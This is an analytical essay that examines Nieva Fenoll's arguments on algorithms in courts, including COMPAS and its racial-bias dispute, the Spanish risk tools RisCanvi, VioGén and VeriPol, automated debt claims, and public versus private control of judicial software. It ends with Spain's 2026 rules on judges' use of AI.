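Secrecy was at issue in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the trial judge had considered a COMPAS score that Loomis could not properly examine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider the score alongside other information but may not let it decide the sentence, and it required warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Nieva Fenoll said in 2022 that this might be for the best, because the court might have approved the tool. The Wisconsin rule is hard to enforce. If he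 is right about anchoring, a judge who sees "high risk" before reading the rest of the file cannot easily treat the score as one factor among many.

He also fears a feedback loop in which courts convict more members of a group that a tool rates as dangerous, those convictions enter the data, and the tool then rates the group as even more dangerous. COMPAS does not decide guilt, but its ratings could lead to more convictions through pre-trial detention. The economists Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) found that detention makes US defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them plead guilty. The loop also requires someone to update the tool with the new convictions, and Nieva Fenoll does not show that this has happened with COMPAS.

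### Is COMPAS racist?

In the 2022 article, Nieva Fenoll called COMPAS "undoubtedly racist" and suspected its makers of targeting certain groups on purpose, but he gave no evidence of intent. The COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, although answers about arrests or neighbourhood can partly reveal it.

His source is a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters compared the COMPAS scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

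Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with higher scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Corbett-Davies and three colleagues made a similar point that year in a *Washington Post* article, according to whose headline the bias is "actually not that clear". Nieva Fenoll cites the article in a footnote but does not answer it.

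Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 out of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool rates 60 per cent of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60 per cent of the people it rates as high risk reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, or 40 per cent of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, or 17 per cent of the 700 who do not reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that, when reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can have equally reliable scores for both groups and also the same rates of false positives and false negatives.

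So "undoubtedly" is too strong, because the answer depends on which errors matter most. Nieva Fenoll stresses the presumption of innocence, so he has good reason to choose ProPublica's measure, which counts the harmless people whom the tool labels dangerous. The data also record arrests and charges, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the tool may exaggerate the difference between the groups, and checking that its scores are equally reliable for both groups would not reveal the problem.

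### Is it better than people?

His claim that COMPAS is no more accurate than a human being comes from a study by two computer scientists, Dressel and Farid (2018). They gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from the ProPublica data and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Individuals were right about 62 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer for each defendant was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well.

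But the participants, unlike judges, learned after each answer whether it was right. Lin and three colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same result. In three other sets of data, however, algorithms did better than people, and the gap was especially large when participants received no feedback. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more information. Later research therefore contradicts Nieva Fenoll's claim as a general rule. The two-input formula is more damaging to COMPAS, because courts have little reason to accept a secret program when a public one performs about as well.

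### What happened to the Spanish tools

Nieva Fenoll considered RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use, less controversial than COMPAS. He called two police tools, VioGén and VeriPol, somewhat naive, but did not explain either judgement. A University of Valencia team has since examined the three Spanish tools, using data mostly up to 2022. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, found that secrecy was their main shared problem, though RisCanvi was much more open than the others.

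RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or behave dangerously. The Catalan authorities tested it on 675 prisoners, with a control group of 225. According to Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, the authorities reported that predictions were 67 per cent reliable with clinical judgement alone and 75 per cent reliable with the algorithm. This is further evidence against the claim that tools are no better than people, but it comes from the government that runs the tool.

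An official told AlgorithmWatch, for its article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, that no outsider had audited RisCanvi in eleven years. The government commissioned an external audit in 2023, which judged the algorithm's predictive capacity "robust". Officials now put its success rate at 75 to 80 per cent and are recalibrating it, according to the newspaper Ara. That rate means little by itself, because if one prisoner in five reoffends, a program that rated everyone low risk would be right 80 per cent of the time.

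For violent reoffending, Martínez Garay found that RisCanvi identifies low-risk prisoners fairly well but wrongly rates many others as high risk. She considers it reasonable to relax a prisoner's conditions because of a low score, but not to tighten them automatically because of a high one. The team also found unusually severe ratings for prisoners with mental health problems, addictions or very poor backgrounds, but not for foreigners. Nieva Fenoll's worries about COMPAS therefore apply to RisCanvi more than his mild comment suggests.

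Police use VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The designers accepted many false alarms to miss fewer women in danger. Martínez Garay thinks this is reasonable for police protection, which hardly restricts the man's rights, but not for a judge deciding whether to detain him. The team also found signs, in incomplete data, that the system protected women born outside Spain less well.

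The Interior Ministry overhauled VioGén in January 2025 and described the changes as a scheduled update. Spain in English (2025) reported that a *New York Times* investigation had found that officers rarely challenged the program's ratings, and that dozens of women it had rated at low or no risk were later killed. Those deaths do not show how accurate the program is, because even a good program will miss some killings when they are so rare. The officers' deference is more worrying, and supports Nieva Fenoll's decision to keep scores out of his evidence tool.

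VeriPol was supposed to detect false reports of robbery from their wording. Its developers trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015, of which 588 were false. Words such as "lawyer" and "insurance" made a report more suspicious, while mention of a bus made it less so. The police claimed an accuracy of more than 90 per cent when they introduced it in 2018. But false reports were far less common in practice than in the training data. In 2019 police concluded that only 2,338 of the 49,702 reports they analysed, about 5 per cent, were false. If that figure was correct and the tool was right about 90 per cent of both true and false reports, fewer than a third of the reports it flagged were false.

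A more basic mistake in the design was that VeriPol analysed the wording of the police officers who wrote the reports, not that of the complainants. Even with the complainants' own words, it would have looked for signs of lying in how the story was told, much as judges do when they watch a witness's face. The Interior Ministry told Civio that police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024 because it was not valid in judicial proceedings (*Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*, 2025).

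## Which decisions he would automate and who should control the system

In May 2022 Nieva-Fenoll based a rule on his distinction between processing a case and judging it. Under this rule, software may run the procedure but may not decide the outcome, except in truly repetitive cases. He called this an ethical limit that nobody should ever cross, because beyond it programmers and whoever influences them, rather than judges, would be deciding cases.

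The exception includes unopposed debt claims, many evictions, mass claims by bank customers over the same contract terms, and simple divorces. An app could grant an uncontested divorce, calculate the maintenance and start dividing the property, and a court could adjust the figures later. Nieva Fenoll argued in his essay *Inteligencia artificial y justicia*, first published in April 2023 as "Perder el control", that this would change little, since court staff have for decades handled the most repetitive cases from start to finish, including the judgment.

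In the 2025 Brazilian edition of his book, Nieva-Fenoll also lists the admission of evidence in civil cases and the selection of appeals among the decisions a machine could make. These are harder to fit within his limit. He has pointed out that a judge who excludes evidence influences the outcome.

### A debt claim from filing to seizure

Under the scheme Nieva-Fenoll described in 2022, a furniture maker owed €4,000 by a restaurant owner would open an app, enter the debtor's name and the amount, and upload the invoice. The app would send the debtor an order to pay, with a warning that if he objects, the case will become an ordinary lawsuit and he may face a penalty if he loses.

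If the debtor does not reply, the program searches the property registers and other databases for his assets. It then chooses what to seize by weighing the creditor's benefit against the harm to the debtor, because Nieva Fenoll sees no sense in making a debtor destitute. It might take the money in a savings account and leave the van that the debtor needs for work. If the program chooses the van and the debtor's sister says it belongs to her, the automatic process stops and a judge decides.

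Nieva Fenoll estimates that cases like this, which now take months or years, could be over in about ten days at most. He expects many of them to disappear, because debtors who use slow courts to gain time would have no reason to hold out. He admits that many lawyers would lose work.

Spanish law gives the debtor twenty days to pay or object, so faster computers alone would not achieve this. The legislature would also have to shorten that period, as Nieva Fenoll proposes, which would give debtors less time to find a lawyer.

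A debtor's silence also does not prove that the claim is sound. In 2012 the European Court of Justice considered a Spanish payment-order case about a car loan with late-payment interest of 29 per cent. It held that a court must be able to examine whether such a term is unfair even if the consumer has not objected. A program could easily flag that rate. Other unfair terms are less obvious, and recognising them takes the kind of judgement that Nieva Fenoll wants to keep for judges.

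As a safeguard, he would let a judge halt an automated case that turns out to be different, with the help of alerts from the system. But the alerts will work only for differences that the designers foresaw. In 2022 he warned that a machine would give the same answer in cases that look identical, even if the people in them live in very different circumstances. In eviction cases, for example, two tenants may owe the same rent, but only one may have small children and nowhere to go.

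### The Estonian "robot judge"

Nieva-Fenoll cited Estonia as the best-known experiment in automated judging. He called the results somewhat disappointing, because the system handled only claims of up to €7,000 and had proved unusable in atypical cases.

Estonia had no such system. The figure goes back to a 2019 article in the magazine Wired. Other outlets repeated it, including Legal Cheek in *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*. In February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* called the Wired article misleading and said that there had never been such a project, "or even an ambition", in the country's public sector. Nieva Fenoll had consulted most of his online sources by December 2021, but his article came out three months after the denial.

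The mistake removes his only evidence about how an automated judge handles unusual cases. It weakens his proposal less, because Estonia's actual plan was close to what he proposed. The Estonian Ministry of Justice wanted to automate the national payment-order procedure, which handles about half of all civil cases. Software already generated and sent the documents and tracked the deadlines, while court officials ran the procedure.

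### From the independent judge to the independent programmer

Nieva Fenoll thinks that pressure affects judges through their emotions. A machine has no emotions, so nobody can frighten or flatter it. In *Technology and fundamental rights in the judicial process* (2022), he argued that anyone who wants to influence the result will instead turn to the person who writes the algorithm, and that computer professionals have none of the guarantees that protect a judge's independence.

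He thinks this transfer of power starts long before a machine decides anything. A search engine for case law ranks rulings. If it puts a minority line of cases far down the list, judges will stop citing those cases, and the line may disappear although nobody has overruled it. A risk score, such as the one COMPAS produces, affects the decision more directly.

In a shorter essay on the same subject, *Artificial intelligence and fundamental rights in the judicial process*, Nieva-Fenoll imagines a court in which a machine decides everything. Much of the right of defence exists to make a human judge pay attention, and a machine is never distracted. The machine would accept every claim without formalities and check the documents and expert reports against what each side says. Witnesses would probably disappear from civil cases, and eloquence would be useless.

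On appeal, the losing party would have to explain why the algorithm had decided that particular case wrongly. Nieva-Fenoll concedes that this would not be easy, and that a good defence might depend on being able to hire someone who understands both law and algorithms. He suggests that the court's own application could supply the defence in the most common cases. He also thinks criminal courts could do without prosecutors, since an unemotional machine could investigate and judge without losing its impartiality. This is hard to reconcile with his warning in the same year that machines can have worse confirmation bias than people.

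He expects supreme courts to disappear too, once the system contains a precise record of what the legislature intended. But he argues that laws must adapt to the times and that judges are essential to this. Supreme courts do much of the adapting, which a record of the legislature's past intentions cannot do.

Res judicata would cause fewer problems, because the databases would show at once that a court had already decided the matter. It is harder to determine whether the earlier judgment blocks a new claim. Suppose a man sues for a field he says he bought, and loses. He then sues again, claiming that he acquired it through long possession. The computer will find the first judgment, but someone must already have decided whether a claim on a different ground can go ahead. Nieva-Fenoll wants the legislature to settle such questions in advance, without completely rigid rules.

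Nieva-Fenoll forecasts such a court but does not recommend it. In the essay, he recommends that legislatures regulate the use of artificial intelligence in court without sacrificing any fundamental right, that somebody watch the programmers closely, and that the algorithms be open to inspection.

One of the forecasts clearly attracts him, though, in which software reads social networks and search engines to learn what people consider just, and applies the law accordingly. In the longer article he wrote that its rulings would obviously be better "in scientific terms" than those of individual judges. He would not let public feeling distort the facts or the law. But his account of the presumption of innocence starts from the public's tendency to suspect anyone on trial, and a program that learned about justice from social networks would learn that suspicion too.

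### The case against private companies

Nieva Fenoll fears that a few very large companies, whose directors nobody elected, will end up running the courts' software. He expects them to begin by handling everyday disputes quickly, which would make them popular, and later to steer the cases that affect their interests. He points out that eBay and Meta already offer to settle disputes in which they have a stake.

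In his most detailed example, a company that controls the software slows evictions. Small landlords can no longer rely on their rent, so they sell, and prices fall. The company buys the homes, and once it dominates the market, it speeds up evictions again and sets whatever rents it likes. In another version, the company slows debt claims until its smaller competitors run out of cash.

He gives no case of a company doing this to a court, and the housing plot would be hard to hide, because landlords and their lawyers would notice the delays within months. His argument about secrecy is stronger. Outside auditors struggle to follow what an algorithm does even when its owner cooperates, and a company can refuse to cooperate by claiming intellectual property rights, as the makers of COMPAS did.

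### Six steps to a public system

His answer is that the state should build the software itself, in six steps:

1. The state recruits mathematicians, computer scientists and telecommunications engineers, and perhaps psychologists and sociologists. It examines their personalities as well as their qualifications, to keep out fanatics, and gives them the same guarantees of independence as judges.
2. It defines the aims. Software takes over simple, repetitive cases and the collection of money judgments. In interim measures, evidence and legal reasoning, it only offers ideas to the judge.
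3. Parliament approves these aims by a large majority, in a statute that specifies where a machine may replace the judge and where it never may.
4. Judges and court clerks fill in his questionnaires about their reasons.
5. The technicians build the application from the answers, not from a mass of past judgments.
6. The state discloses the algorithms, so that the parties and their lawyers know what they are facing.

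The statute in step three is also meant to regulate recruitment, so it should come before the state hires its staff, not after. Disclosure would be most useful for the kind of program he has in mind, which follows criteria written by people. If the state instead used a large language model and published its billions of numerical parameters, a defendant would learn almost nothing from them about why he lost.

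Nieva Fenoll also warns against later privatisation. Governments may tire of paying for maintenance and hand the system to a contractor, as they have done with postal and energy services. He equates this with letting a company train and select the judges.

### Could the government abuse it?

A year before he published this plan, Nieva-Fenoll warned that total automation would let the executive impose its line on judges, because the executive usually pays for the technology. He referred to China in a footnote. In his other 2022 article, he mentions the danger that a company, "either private or public", could own and manipulate the justice system.

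The 2023 plan does not fully address this warning. A government that wanted fewer evictions before an election could slow them as easily as the company in his example. Nieva Fenoll replies that democracies have the means to prevent a state-run Big Brother, and his plan includes some of them: the statute, the guarantees for staff, outside checks and open algorithms. But he does not specify who would appoint the head of the new body or protect its budget. In the same essay he complains that political parties place loyal people in the highest courts, and those parties could use the personality checks to select loyal programmers.

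Requiring a large majority in parliament is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Appointing members of the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, the council that governs Spain's judges, also requires a large majority, and the parties could not agree on new members from the end of 2018 until the middle of 2024.

A public system still has advantages over a private one, because voters can remove a government and the state would have no commercial secrets to protect. The danger he identified in 2022 comes mainly from letting the body that pays for the software also check it. The plan therefore needs a separate auditor with access to the code.

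### Spain's rules for judges

Spain introduced a division of this kind in January 2026. Under the Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), judges may use only systems provided by the council or by the authorities responsible for the administration of justice, and the council audits the systems those authorities provide.

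Judges may use these systems to search for law and precedents, organise the documents in a case, and prepare summaries and internal working notes. They may also have a system draft a judgment, but only if they ask for the draft, can change all of it, and review it personally, completely and critically. They may not let a system decide, weigh the evidence or interpret the law in their place. They also may not use one to profile people or assess risk unless the law expressly authorises it. They may use outside tools such as ChatGPT to study public sources, but they must never enter case data.

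These rules are stricter than Nieva Fenoll's because they make no exception for repetitive cases. But they bind only judges, and in Spain court clerks do most of the work on an unopposed payment order. A decree-law of December 2023 already provides for automated procedural acts, so it may still be possible to automate debt claims as he proposes. By August 2026 Spanish projects were automating repetitive tasks to speed up procedure, according to El Derecho's *Justicia incorpora soluciones de inteligencia artificial y robotización* (2026).

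The rules provide less openness than his plan. The council may audit the software, but the instruction gives the parties no right to examine it and does not require judges to disclose its use to them. Spain also lacks the statute he wanted. The government issued the 2023 rules as an urgent decree, which needs only a simple majority in Congress to remain in force. Late in 2026, El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales* still discussed the absence of a clear procedural framework.

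Private software has reached the courts through individual judges, a route that Nieva Fenoll did not describe. He imagined governments signing contracts with large companies. In May 2026 the council opened disciplinary proceedings against a provincial court judge who had uploaded a whole case file to ChatGPT, used it to draft the judgment and forgotten to delete his questions, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reports in *La inteligencia artificial en los sistemas judiciales* that individual judges in many countries use such tools as the need arises.

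Even a judge who obeys the rules may gradually lose control. In Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano's *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), Andrés Montalbán Losada, a judge in Murcia who uses these tools daily, described the real threat as a judge who still signs the decision but is no longer its author. He said this happens because the software has already chosen the sources and ranked the arguments. Nieva Fenoll had made much the same point about search engines. Requiring a "critical" review does not solve this, since it is hard to tell from a signed judgment how critically the judge read the draft.

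### The standstill of 2022

Nieva Fenoll's forecasts about the technology have aged badly, except on legal drafting. In May 2022 he thought progress had evidently stalled, which he attributed to the difficulty of building and training algorithms, and perhaps to companies' preference for collecting data they could sell. He told readers not to be alarmed, because the technology would enter the courts slowly, at least for the time being, but ChatGPT appeared that November. He also noticed that argument-writing software was already succeeding in large law firms, and predicted that courts would probably soon use it too. The instruction of 2026 mentions several official projects to draft judgments, including one for the commercial courts.

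He also held that machines cannot create, because they always rely on the data they already have, whereas people can improvise. He limited this claim to the technology of the time, and it no longer holds. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July a counterexample found with another model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that anyone would find this counterexample by brute force.

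So a lack of creativity is no longer a good reason to keep machines from judging. But courts cannot test a surprising interpretation of a statute the way mathematicians can check a surprising proof line by line. Someone has to take responsibility for choosing the interpretation, which is a better argument for human judges than his argument about creativity.

His objection that tools trained on old judgments inherit their errors has lasted better, and it does not depend on whether the tools can be creative. A model trained on rulings by judges who trusted witnesses with a firm voice can write an original paragraph about a new witness and still treat a firm voice as a sign of truth. The official drafting projects will need to deal with this problem if their tools learn from past rulings, and a judge who shares the old belief is unlikely to notice the error when reviewing the draft.
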